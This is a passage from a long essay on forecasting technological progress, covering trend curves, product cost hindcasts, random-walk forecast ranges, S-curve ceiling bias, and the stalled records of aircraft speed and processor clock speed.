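The meaning of λ is clearest in the doubling time. Taking the logarithm of y and differentiating gives a growth rate of β / (1 + λ(α + βt)), so the doubling time at date t is

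D(t) = (ln 2 / β)(1 + λ(α + βt))

The doubling time changes by λ ln 2 years each year, so it stays constant if λ is zero and shortens by about 0.07 years each year, or seven years in a century, if λ is −0.1. Nagy and colleagues tested whether the data were compatible with λ = 0. They rejected constant exponential growth in all six series because λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount, which means that doubling times had shrunk for storage, transmission and calculation.

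A doubling time that keeps shrinking in a straight line eventually reaches zero, and the formula then gives infinite performance. That is physically impossible, so the formula must fail at some point. Nagy and colleagues calculated the date when each series would reach infinity but considered these dates far too uncertain to mean anything.

They also tried two other accelerating curves. One was a kinked line on the logarithmic plot: growth at one constant rate until some year, and at another constant rate afterwards. The other was a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. To compare the curves they used the Bayesian information criterion,

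BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n the number of data points and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better, and extra parameters count against a curve. The kinked line has six parameters, the two smooth curves five each and the plain exponential four. The kinked line scored better than the formula with λ in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than it in four. However, the differences were too small to settle which of the three was right.

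A made-up example shows why. Suppose a metric's doubling time falls smoothly from ten years in 1900 to about three in 2000, raising performance roughly 135,000-fold. A kinked line with a doubling time of about seven and a half years until 1965 and a little over four years after that can, with the best placement, stay within about 25% of the smooth curve all century. If both are extended, the smooth curve is 18 times higher than the kinked line in 2020 and about 700 times higher by 2030. Real records contain much more scatter than 25%. Nordhaus reports that estimates for the same early calculating machine can differ by a factor of three.

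If progress accelerates smoothly, a forecaster should expect the next decade to be faster than the last. The forecaster should instead extend the recent rate if progress changed pace only once, and worry about when it will change again. Nagy and colleagues expected the kinked line to forecast poorly despite its good scores, because a model that allows one unexplained change of pace gives no reason to rule out more. They also stress that all these results describe existing data and are weak evidence of how well any of the curves would predict.

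### The break in computing, and Kurzweil's five paradigms

For computing, Nordhaus favours a break in the trend around 1944, though his statistical test can't distinguish that year from the years near it with much confidence. He found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considers the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only twelve. But after decades of work on mechanical calculators, the best pre-war machines were just 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and speeds then rose by many orders of magnitude. A change that large would still be clear if the early figures were off by a factor of three, although its date would be less certain.

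Jurvetson (2009), in *Transcending Moore's Law*, sees no such break in the same history. He writes that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the long-term course of computing, and that a general capability such as computation or storage tends to follow a pure exponential. He also warned Nagy and colleagues that anyone who picks segments of a curve by eye can tell whatever story they like. The warning is fair, but Nordhaus estimated his break statistically, and the six rejections of a constant rate count against a pure exponential with or without a kink.

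Nordhaus's later figures show in more detail what happened when paradigms changed. By his regression, converted here into ordinary percentages, the cost of computing fell by 36% a year in the decade from 1945, 35% from 1955, 30% from 1965, 19% from 1975, 52% from 1985 and 46% from 1995. Transistor machines replaced vacuum-tube machines between 1956 and 1961, and the regression shows no statistically significant change of pace around then. This is probably the clearest example of a trend persisting through a change of paradigm. The microprocessor, which appeared in 1971, is a less clear case, because the slowest post-war decade followed soon after, for reasons Nordhaus could not explain, and the sharp acceleration came only in the mid-1980s.

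The 1944 break, in contrast, came just as engineers moved from gears and relays to electronics. As with the arrival of electrical power lines, the new technology brought a much steeper trend. Koh and Magee's strong claim, that capability shows no discontinuity even when the technology changes, does not describe either case well. In both, extending the old trend would have given a forecast that was much too low.

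The best-known account of these changes is by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who counts five paradigms of computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe his version of the envelope curve as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before. Kurzweil calls the result the law of accelerating returns. In the simple model of stacked logistic curves, long-run growth was ln(r)/T, so it accelerates only if ceilings rise by increasingly large multiples (r) or successors arrive at increasingly short intervals (T). To describe this acceleration, Kurzweil proposes a double exponential, which Nagy and colleagues placed a close third among the accelerating curves.

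Kurzweil also extends his law back to the formation of matter after the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini note that critics often accuse him of making a religious argument here. Whether or not they are right, a record of calculating machines is evidence only about calculating machines. Kurzweil's record contains four changes of paradigm and Nordhaus's six, but the difference matters little because both describe a single function in a single industry, where each generation of engineers learned from the last.

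### What the databases contain

The Performance Curve Database, which the Santa Fe Institute put online, seems to offer a larger body of evidence. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used 62 series from it to compare formulas for forecasting costs. The series fall into four groups (chemicals, hardware, energy and other) and cover 10 to 39 years. Each gives a price or cost per unit and the quantity produced. The researchers included every series they could find that kept the same unit throughout and had both kinds of data for at least ten consecutive years.

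These data are useful for studying how products get cheaper, but Koh and Magee asked a different question. Each of the 62 series follows one product, such as beer, refined cane sugar, aluminium, magnesium, transistors, computer memory chips or offshore gas pipelines. The solar series tracks the cost of photovoltaic power and would end if photovoltaics disappeared, whereas a functional series for electricity would continue with whatever replaced them. By that test, almost none of the 62 follow a function across paradigms.

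Some cases are debatable. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that a transistor sold singly in the 1960s is a very different object from one of the billions on a modern chip. Urea is the same substance whichever process made it, so a price series for a bulk chemical can continue through a change in manufacturing method. But the series would not show the arrival of a different fertiliser that worked better than urea.

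Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*, a later and much-used collection, has the same character. It presents the series that Farmer and Lafond analysed in 2016, most of which come from the Santa Fe database. It includes one series that clearly measures a function, the cost of reading a human-size genome from 2001 onwards. That cost fell far faster after laboratories switched to a new family of sequencing methods around 2008, so this is another case where a new paradigm steepened the trend.

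The Santa Fe site also holds the six information series from Koh and Magee. These and their eight energy series are the main long records that test whether trends persist, but they provide fewer than fourteen independent tests. Two of the energy metrics, battery energy per dollar and engine power per dollar, had no change of leading technology. The remaining twelve cover six functions, and metrics for the same function often rely on the same machines. For example, a computer that sets a record for calculations per second per dollar will often be near the record for calculations per second. Six histories, most of them a century or more long, are useful but too few to estimate precisely how often trends persist.

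Other collections might add to them. The *Engineering System Evolution Database* has more than 100,000 data points on 31 performance measures for seven kinds of system, including lamps, passenger aircraft, refrigerators and rockets. Because it groups data by system, a series for lamps could in principle run from filament bulbs to LEDs.

### Which records survive to be studied

Long records are likely to come from successful technologies. A product that fails after four years never accumulates the ten years of data that the Santa Fe collection requires. Nagy and colleagues (2013) mention in passing that annual production rarely falls by much in their data, as one would expect if declining products had dropped out of the record or never entered it.

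The choice of function can have a similar effect. Nobody in 1900 had much reason to track calculations per second per dollar, and we pay attention to it now because it rose so far. Other functions matter at least as much to daily life. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* points out that food, energy and transport depend on processes that improve slowly: American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950, and steam turbogenerators became about 1.5% a year more efficient during the twentieth century. Neither of Koh and Magee's papers studies the matter column of their classification, which covers trucks, warehouses and blast furnaces.

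Their energy study partly answers this objection. They had settled on the approach for information before they applied it to energy, where they could not be sure of finding the same pattern. Seven of the eight energy metrics showed no clear sign of levelling off, which makes it less likely that steady growth is peculiar to computers, but the objection still applies to the functions they left out.

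How a function is bounded can matter even more than which function is chosen. Koh and Magee's metrics for energy storage cover batteries, capacitors and flywheels but exclude fuel, which a footnote acknowledges is clearly superior. A litre of petrol holds about as much energy as it did a century ago. If the function included every means of storing energy, the best available performance would have stayed nearly flat, while batteries improved far below it. Information storage has a similar problem. By Koh and Magee's account, mechanical and electronic storage became cheaper than printing on paper only around 1990, after some eighty years of exponential improvement. A curve of the most information that could be stored per dollar by any means, including paper, would therefore have followed paper for most of the century and then turned sharply upwards.

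Both exclusions are defensible, since a phone cannot run on petrol and a computer cannot search a printed page unaided. But in each case the smooth trend is for a function defined partly by how it is done, as electrical or machine-readable storage. A forecaster who defined the function purely by what users wanted would have found a long plateau followed by a new technology taking over, and would have needed to study that technology to predict the takeover.

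Keeping only record-setting points adds its own bias, because a series of records can only rise. If people lose or give up a capability, its old record still stands. Stalls are also easy to overlook, because twenty years without progress add no points to the fit and leave only a gap. Records also depend on how many machines people measure. If engineers made no progress but tested ten times as many computers, the best one would probably still beat the old record.

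Nordhaus's figures for the median computer of each period can fall as well as rise, so they can be used to check how much it matters to keep only the record-setting machines. Median computing power increased by a factor of about 47 billion between 1900–39 and 2000–06. Growth slowed sharply once, when the median barely doubled between the 1970s and the 1980s as small personal computers entered the data, although the cost per calculation continued to fall quickly. Keeping only the records could not have produced a rise of that size, but it may well have hidden pauses of ten or twenty years.

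## How accurate such forecasts have been

A formula can fit a century of records closely and still forecast badly. The usual test is a *hindcast*, in which the tester picks a past date, fits the formula only to data up to that date, and compares the forecast with what followed. Repeating this for every usable date and for many technologies produces thousands of tested forecasts. The largest hindcasts so far use the costs of single products, because those make up most of the available records.

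### Six formulas and 62 products

In their 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues hindcast the costs of 62 products with six formulas from earlier writers. Two of these matter most:

Moore's law: y = B e^(−mt)

Wright's law: y = B x^(−w)

Here y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time in years, x is the total number of units produced so far, and B, m and w are constants fitted to each product. Theodore Wright proposed the second formula in 1936, in an article on the cost of aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, unlike Moore's law, cost stops falling if production stops. The familiar 20% saving per doubling of cumulative production corresponds to a w of about 0.32.

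In the table, q is annual production, so x − q is the total up to the previous year.

| Law | Cost is proportional to | Result in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | x^(−w) | Best overall |
| Moore | e^(−mt) | Close behind, weaker at long horizons |
| Wright with a one-year lag | (x − q)^(−w) | Similar to Wright |
| Goddard | q^(−s) | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | q^(−s) (x − q)^(−w) | Worst at long horizons |
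| Nordhaus | e^(−mt) x^(−w) | Dropped from the ranking |

Nordhaus's formula, which combines Moore's and Wright's, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. They blame overfitting, in which a formula with more constants to adjust fits the random variation in past data along with the trend. They suspect that the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula, which also has an extra constant, overfits too.

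The gaps between the remaining five were small. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between actual and forecast cost, and found that the square root of its size grew roughly in a straight line:

√|error| ≈ a + bτ

where τ is the number of years ahead. Across the five formulas, a was between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. With values in the middle of those ranges, a typical forecast is off by about 10% after one year, 24% after five years and 55% after ten, and by a factor of three after twenty. The choice of product mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Beer, aluminium and refined cane sugar were among the easiest to forecast.

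### Why Wright and Moore nearly tie

The economist Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why two such different laws could give the same answers. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = A e^(gt). Solving for time gives t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting that into Moore's law gives

y = B (x/A)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. If cost falls by about 10% a year and cumulative production grows by about 36% a year, for instance, cost falls by 20% with each doubling. Nobody looking at that product's record could say whether time or experience was responsible. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production did grow roughly exponentially for almost every product, and that the fitted values of w clustered closely around m/g.

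The two laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production in the example began to grow by 17% a year, half the old logarithmic rate, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by about 5% a year, while Moore's law would still predict about 10%. After ten years, the cost forecast from Wright's law would be about 65% higher than the one from Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues say that their database has too few such cases to show which law is right.

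Wright's narrow win is also partly due to how the test works. Wright's law predicts cost from production, and the hindcasts used the actual later production figures. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which adds a source of error that Moore's law doesn't have.

Agreement between the two laws is also little reason to be more confident in a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the laws' errors directly and found that they nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

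### Progress as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula as a line through all the earlier data and read the forecast off the line. This causes problems when the latest figure is far from the line. In 2009, solar power cost more than its long-run trend, partly because materials had become more expensive, so their solar forecast showed a sudden price drop in the first year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest figure instead. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*:

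yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock nₜ is random, with mean zero and standard deviation K. In a random walk, a bad year permanently raises the expected path of cost, whereas in the older treatment cost is expected to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially at short horizons.

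To forecast τ years ahead, they estimated the drift from the last m yearly changes and extended it from the latest cost:

ŷₜ₊τ = yₜ + μ̂τ, where μ̂ = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ)/m

The intermediate values cancel out, so only the first and last costs affect the estimated drift. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, one a year, and their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift will also be slightly off. Its variance is K²/m, and since the forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, this contributes τ²K²/m. The total is

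K²(τ + τ²/m)

The forecaster has to estimate K from the same short record, which adds more uncertainty. Measured in units of the estimated K², the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

For short horizons, most of the forecast error comes from future shocks. Error in the estimated drift contributes as much when the horizon is as long as the record, and more beyond that. So when a forecaster extends a five-year trend by twenty years, most of the expected error comes from uncertainty about the trend's slope.

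Consider a product that costs $100 today and has become cheaper at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year, with K also at 0.10. These are Farmer and Lafond's estimates for titanium sponge, the porous raw form of the metal. The forecaster has ten yearly changes to work from, which takes eleven years of prices, and wants to look five years ahead. Then τ + τ²/m is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, and the expected squared error is 9/7 × 7.5, or about 9.6 times the estimated K². For a 95% range, the forecaster uses Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which stretches the range to allow for the small sample. The multiplier is 2.26, so the logarithm of cost could be off by

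2.26 × 0.10 × √7.5 = 0.62

in either direction, a factor of 1.86. The central forecast is $61 and the range runs from $33 to $113. After a decade in which the price fell by almost two-thirds, there would still be about one chance in twenty that the product will cost more in five years than it does now.

Even this range is probably too narrow. When Farmer and Lafond tested the formula, the squared errors were about twice what it predicted. They concluded that shocks are correlated, so that a good year tends to be followed by another good one, and added a term that carries part of each shock into the next year:

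yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here vₜ is the new shock and θ is the share carried over. The errors matched the model when θ was 0.63. The table applies both versions to the $100 product, but the formula for correlated shocks is only approximate when the record is this short.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $71–$115 | $71–$115 |
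| 5 | $61 | $33–$113 | $27–$136 |
| 10 | $37 | $13–$101 | $10–$141 |
| 20 | $14 | $2–$78 | $1–$142 |

In Farmer and Lafond's sample, technologies that improved faster also had a higher K, which widens their forecast ranges. K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the logarithmic rate of improvement. The price of computer memory chips, for example, fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.45 a year, with a K of 0.38. Assuming independent shocks, a forecast based on ten yearly changes has a central estimate of about a 90% fall in price over five years, with a 95% range from a 99% fall to an 11% rise.

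### How well the ranges held up

Farmer and Lafond hindcast 53 technologies, estimating each drift from only five yearly changes. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. With θ at 0.63, errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the model predicted, and their distribution was also close to the prediction. Removing a random half of the technologies made little difference.

Longer records gave better forecasts, up to sixteen yearly changes, the most that the data allowed to be tested properly. This is some of the best evidence that a product's rate of progress is fairly stable, because if rates shifted often, older data would make forecasts worse. More than about eleven years ahead, though, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The size of this bias is uncertain because fewer technologies had records long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

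The agreement is less impressive than thousands of forecasts might suggest, partly because many of them overlap. A forecast made in 1980 for 1990 shares most of its data and most of the period it predicts with one made in 1981 for 1991. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by applying the same procedure to simulated technologies with the same record lengths. But they also chose θ to match the errors that the model was meant to predict. When they estimated θ from the individual price series, they got about 0.25, a value that their tests rejected. The model therefore succeeded in predicting how errors grow with the forecast horizon, but the overall width of its ranges was partly fitted to those errors.

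The choice of technologies may also have helped. The researchers began with 66 and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. The ranges are therefore calibrated for technologies that improved enough over the full period to pass the test.

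Farmer and Lafond recommend using extrapolation alongside expert judgement. But they caution that experts' accuracy is hard to check and that some experts have a stake in the answer. They give the example of forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, which for several decades were too low by roughly a factor of three. The example is awkward for them because nuclear power is one of the technologies their own hindcasts leave out.

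They forecast solar panel prices from 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. They estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost as much or more in 2030. Putting their figures into the formula gives a central forecast for 2030 of about 15 cents, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to just over $1.10. They also estimated the chance that solar panels would become cheaper than a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not improving on average. That chance reached one-half around 2024. A similar calculation could estimate when a new paradigm will overtake an old one, provided that the new one already has its own price record.

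### Reading the ceiling off an S-curve

The main alternative is to fit an S-curve and use its ceiling to forecast where progress will end. The worst failure of this method is Magee's logistic fit to Moore's 1965 data, which put the ceiling at less than 10⁴ components per chip. By 2008 that was too low by a factor of at least 100,000.

Extending the exponential would not have done much better over the same period. Moore had seen the number of components on a chip double every year, reaching about 50 in 1965. Another 43 doublings would have put it above 10¹⁴ by 2008, more than 400,000 times the actual number. The random-walk formula gives good reason to expect an error of this kind, because the forecast horizon was several times longer than the record. Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years in 1975. The S-curve failed sooner and forecast too little. Chips passed its supposed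 ceiling in the 1970s, and a forecaster who believed in it would have had no reason to plan for anything beyond.

Such failures are at least partly systematic, since fitted ceilings also came out too low in Wagenvoort's simulations. In the main set of 10,000 curves, the formula and the treatment of noise were both correct, an advantage real forecasters never have. When the curve had reached 5% of its ceiling, the median estimate of that ceiling was about 40% of the true value, and half the estimates were between 20% and 55% of it. The fitted curves also put the midpoint about seven years ahead when it was ten years away. As a result, the forecasts followed the true path until it reached about 20% of its ceiling and then flattened too soon. The bias disappeared only after 30–40% of the curve was visible.

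Estimates of the growth rate, by contrast, were about right even from early data. In the simulations, estimates of the ceiling tended to be too low, and this also happened with other S-curve formulas and other kinds of noise. The difficulty of telling ceilings apart early on does not by itself explain this, because it would scatter the estimates without making them too low.

A common fitting method that misjudged the noise made the estimates worse. The median estimate at 5% rose to 70% of the true ceiling, but half of the estimates ranged from a fifth of the ceiling to twenty times it. Two forecasters using this method on slightly different data could disagree about whether a technology was close to its limit or had almost no limit.

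Wagenvoort also devised a correction. It simulates many curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far their fitted ceilings fall short, and scales up the original estimate accordingly. In simulations with low noise, the median corrected ceiling was close to the true one. The correction worked less well when the noise was doubled, and the real data on solar panels and electric cars were four or five times as noisy as the main simulations.

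An S-curve fitted to AI data in February 2026 could have the same bias, although Wagenvoort's thesis is about adoption. S-curves have also been most successful at forecasting adoption. Wagenvoort and colleagues tested forecasts on the 120 mature technologies in their collection. Even when a technology had reached only 5% of its final adoption, the central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, sometimes decades ahead.

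They got there by changing both the formula and the way they used it. Their curve is

dY/dt = kY(1 − (Y/L)^β)

where Y is adoption, L its ceiling, k the initial growth rate and β a constant that sets the shape. With β = 1 this is the logistic. They used β = 2/3, which makes growth slow down earlier: when adoption is at half its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by 63%, compared with 50% for the logistic. They also did not rely on a single best-fitting ceiling. Their Bayesian method weighs many possible curves by how well each fits the data and how plausible its growth rate and noise are, given what happened with other technologies.

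The researchers chose β and some other settings after examining the complete records, so the test was not entirely blind. According to Wagenvoort's thesis, which includes a version of the study, the original ranges were too narrow at the upper end, so the researchers widened them by an amount fitted to the same 120 technologies. The sample also included only technologies that had succeeded.

The method still can't locate a distant ceiling. For solar power, the thesis estimates that present output is between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level, so the highest plausible ceiling is almost fifty times the lowest. The thesis's 90% range for solar output in 2050 was 13,000–470,000 terawatt-hours a year. Wagenvoort and colleagues narrowed it to 18,000–290,000 in their August 2026 paper, but the top of that range is still about sixteen times the bottom.

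Other recent work on energy adoption is less favourable to fitted S-curves. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) describes wind and solar as growing in pulses, with a long phase of fairly steady growth after the first peak. In its hindcasts, measures based on these phases beat both fitted S-curve parameters and simple year-on-year trends. Tankwa warns that curve fitting is especially prone to overconfidence when a technology is in its formative phase.

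Ceilings are also easier to find for adoption than for performance. A forecaster can often estimate how many households could own a telephone without using the adoption curve, then check the fitted ceiling against that estimate. There may be no comparable figure for calculations per dollar.

### The innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected

Hindcasts reconstruct what a forecaster could have said. Published forecasts are a different kind of test, because nobody could adjust the method afterwards. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and found that fewer than half had arrived on time.

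About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in each of the other fields. Albright's explanation is that, by 1967, capabilities in computing and communication were already rising steadily and costs were falling. Forecasters could ask what would become possible if these trends continued, without knowing how engineers would continue them.

This is only moderate evidence for forecasting by function. Kahn and Wiener listed only things that would happen, and most such predictions eventually come true in a field that improves very quickly. Even a careless optimist would have scored better on computers than in slower fields. A fairer test would include predictions that something would *not* be possible by 2000, since a steady trend should help forecasters get those right too. Albright was also interpreting the results after it was clear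 which trends had lasted.

### From single products to functions

The hindcasts justify forecasting a range for products like those in the samples. Someone with ten or more years of prices for an industrial chemical or a solar panel can extend the trend, use the random-walk formula to set the width of the range, and expect the actual price to fall inside it about as often as stated. The errors behind that formula already include some changes of trend. Farmer and Lafond point to several clear breaks in their data but conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

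However, few of those breaks came from one paradigm replacing another, because almost every series follows one product. The clearest exception is the cost of reading a genome, where the method changed around 2008. That series had a K of 0.83, more than twice that of any other technology among the 66. Genome reading also improved faster than anything else in the sample, and fast improvement normally goes with high noise. Even so, the size of the gap in K suggests that ranges based on ordinary products are too narrow for a function whose paradigm is about to change.

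The start of electronic computing illustrates how much too narrow the range can be. A hypothetical forecaster in 1945 has forty years of records in which the cost of calculation fell by 1% a year, and K is 0.10, which is high for such a slow trend. With independent shocks, the formula gives a 95% range for 1955 of 44% to 185% of the 1945 cost. Nordhaus estimated that the cost actually fell by 36% a year over that decade, which would have brought it to about 1% of its 1945 level. No plausible adjustment for correlated shocks would have widened the range enough to include that. To allow for such a case, a forecaster needs a separate estimate of how often a new paradigm changes the pace of progress, and the cost records of single products provide almost no evidence for one.

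## When performance trends stopped

Extending the pre-war trend in computing would have made forecasts far too low. Other forecasts have been far too high because some trends slowed sharply or stopped. Aircraft speed is the best-known example, partly because of a story in which extrapolation worked very well a few years before it failed.

### The 1953 speed curve

According to The Technium, in 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research wanted to know what kinds of aircraft to fund, so it plotted the speeds of the fastest air vehicles since the Wright brothers. Its staff then extended the curve, which reached orbital speed within four years and the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity soon afterwards. The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in October 1957.

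The evidence for this is thin. The Technium quotes *The Spike*, a book by Damien Broderick. In a mailing-list post that reproduces a passage of the book, Broderick (1997) takes his trend curves from *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an article by the rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine (1961). Stine says that Air Force officers predicted in 1953 that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, but he was writing more than three years after Sputnik and cites no document from 1953.

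Stine did have a well-placed informant, since he worked closely with William O. Davis, a reserve colonel who had once headed the Office of Scientific Research. Davis published his own speed curve in *Air University Quarterly Review* (1960), in an article that discusses why the United States failed to foresee Sputnik. The article mentions no forecast from 1953, which is odd if his former office had got the date right. The office may well have drawn a curve that year, since Stine says the aim was to persuade the Air Force to get moving on space flight, but it is much less certain what the curve predicted.

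A forecaster could not have predicted from aircraft records alone that orbital speed would be reached in 1957. By The Technium's figures, the record rose from 60 km/h in 1905 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, or about 6.5% a year. Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h, which aircraft would have reached around 2003 at that rate, or around 2050 at the slower rate of 1947–53. To get a date in the 1950s, a forecaster had to put rockets on the same curve as aeroplanes, which took some knowledge of rockets, and let the curve bend upwards. Stine describes a curve of this kind, which runs from walking through horses, ships, trains and aeroplanes to ballistic rockets and steepens even on logarithmic paper.

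The same curve also predicted, absurdly, that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds" by 1982. Stine's other curves predicted that by 1981 each person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. Like the accelerating formula of Nagy and colleagues, these curves reach infinity at a definite date, so they were bound to fail. Broderick calls Stine's curves "totally bogus". In an earlier post (1996), he reports that he asked Stine about the failed predictions and that Stine did not back down.

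Experts were wrong in the other direction, predicting spaceflight too late even after Sputnik. According to an editor's introduction to Stine's article, planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and predicted the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Stine himself had predicted a person in orbit in 1967. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, and astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969.

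Still, The Technium exaggerates in saying that a curve on paper was the Air Force's only evidence that space flight was possible. By 1952 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had convinced a writer at *Collier's* magazine that crewed space flight was imminent, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, and the magazine ran an eight-issue series on the subject. In March 1948, a group of civilian scientists advising the US Defense Department had already judged a satellite technically feasible, but they recommended waiting because neither the Navy nor the Air Force had found a use for one that would justify its cost.

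### Where aircraft stopped getting faster

The top speed of crewed aircraft rose from about 970 km/h to more than 2,400 km/h during the 1950s, according to the *Air University Quarterly Review*. That is growth of roughly 10% a year. Progress then slowed, and in July 1976 a US Air Force SR-71 spy plane set a record of about 3,530 km/h that still stands. When *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) compared eight forecasting models, the maximum speed had not risen for eight years.

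An S-curve with a well-founded ceiling did no better than an exponential would have. Garvett and Taneja (1974), in *New Directions for Forecasting Air Travel Passenger Demand*, reproduce a forecast of American aircraft speeds by R. C. Lenz, who worked on forecasting methods for the Air Force. It is a logistic curve that levels off at orbital speed, because an aircraft that flies any faster will start to leave the Earth. In kilometres per hour, the formula is

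v = 28,000 / (1 + 140e^(−0.652x))

where x is the number of decades since 1920. This gives 2,475 km/h for 1960, very close to the actual record. But it also gives about 7,400 km/h for 1980 and 15,900 km/h for 2000, more than four times the SR-71's speed. Lenz had the right physical limit for an aircraft, but progress stopped at about an eighth of it.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post about S-curves, describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of propulsion, such as propellers and turbojets. It says that the last one, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The lack of will is the better explanation, because engineers knew how to go faster than the SR-71, at least for a few minutes. In 1967 the X-15, a crewed rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, flew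 at about 7,270 km/h. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at almost ten times the speed of sound with an air-breathing engine.

The obstacle was that speed gets expensive quickly. Air heats up when an aircraft's nose brings it to a stop, and the resulting temperature is approximately

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude the air is at about −56°C. By this formula, the nose of an ordinary airliner at Mach 0.85 stays well below freezing. At Mach 2 the air there reaches 117°C, which aluminium alloys can just about stand. At Mach 3 it is 333°C, so the SR-71's makers built it mostly of titanium, and at Mach 6 it is around 1,500°C. Each step needs new materials as well as new engines.

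Airliner speeds stopped rising earlier and at a lower level. Lenz found in 1961 that they trailed the speeds of military aircraft by six years in the 1920s and eleven in the 1950s. Combat aircraft passed Mach 2 in the late 1950s, so anyone using this rule would have expected Mach 2 airliners around 1970 or a little later. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, so the rule still worked reasonably well. But Concorde lost money, and its operators retired it in 2003 with nothing to replace it. Most passengers today fly at about 900 km/h, as they did on the first big jets around 1960.

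Successors were discussed throughout this period. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force's budget for fiscal 1962 included money to study a "Spaceplane", but warned that one line of research vital to the project had been virtually abandoned. In the early 1970s, Aerospace, an American industry magazine, described airliners that would fly at three times Concorde's speed on liquid hydrogen, with rocket-propelled transports to follow later. Asking experts would not have reliably corrected the trend either. Garvett and Taneja report a 1970 survey of managers in air transport, half of whom expected a nuclear-powered commercial aircraft by 1995 and a 1,000-seat airliner by 1990, neither of which has appeared.

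How far this counts against forecasting by function depends on which function the forecaster chose. The trend in how fast an object could be moved continued to orbital speed and beyond. The Air Force itself increasingly relied on missiles for speed, and their record stood at about 26,000 km/h by the end of the 1950s. But the trend in how fast a passenger could travel between airports flattened in about 1960. Both functions reasonably describe what an aircraft does for its user, and in 1953 a single curve seemed to cover them.

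The case is also evidence against Davis's inference from his curves that the rate of progress did not depend on the amount of money or even effort. He saw little correlation between technical progress and economic cycles, and he thought more effort mainly shortened the time between a discovery and its production. However, his curves covered a century in which someone had always been willing to pay for the next kind of vehicle, so he could not tell from them what would happen if nobody would pay.

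### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed rose for decades because smaller transistors are better in several ways at once. In the late 1960s, as The Technium recounts, Carver Mead worked out the physics of shrinking them, and Moore later summed up the result as "everything gets better simultaneously". The heat a chip gives off shows how this worked and why it ended. Each transistor uses power roughly in proportion to

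C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes to switch it, per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers make every dimension smaller by a factor s. Capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of s, clock speed can rise by s, and s² times as many transistors fit in the same area. The heat from each square millimetre then changes by a factor of

s² × (1/s) × (1/s²) × s = 1

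so a chip can become faster and more complex without getting hotter. By the early 2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Without the 1/s² from the voltage, the heat grows by s². One generation of shrinking, with s at about 1.4, would double it.

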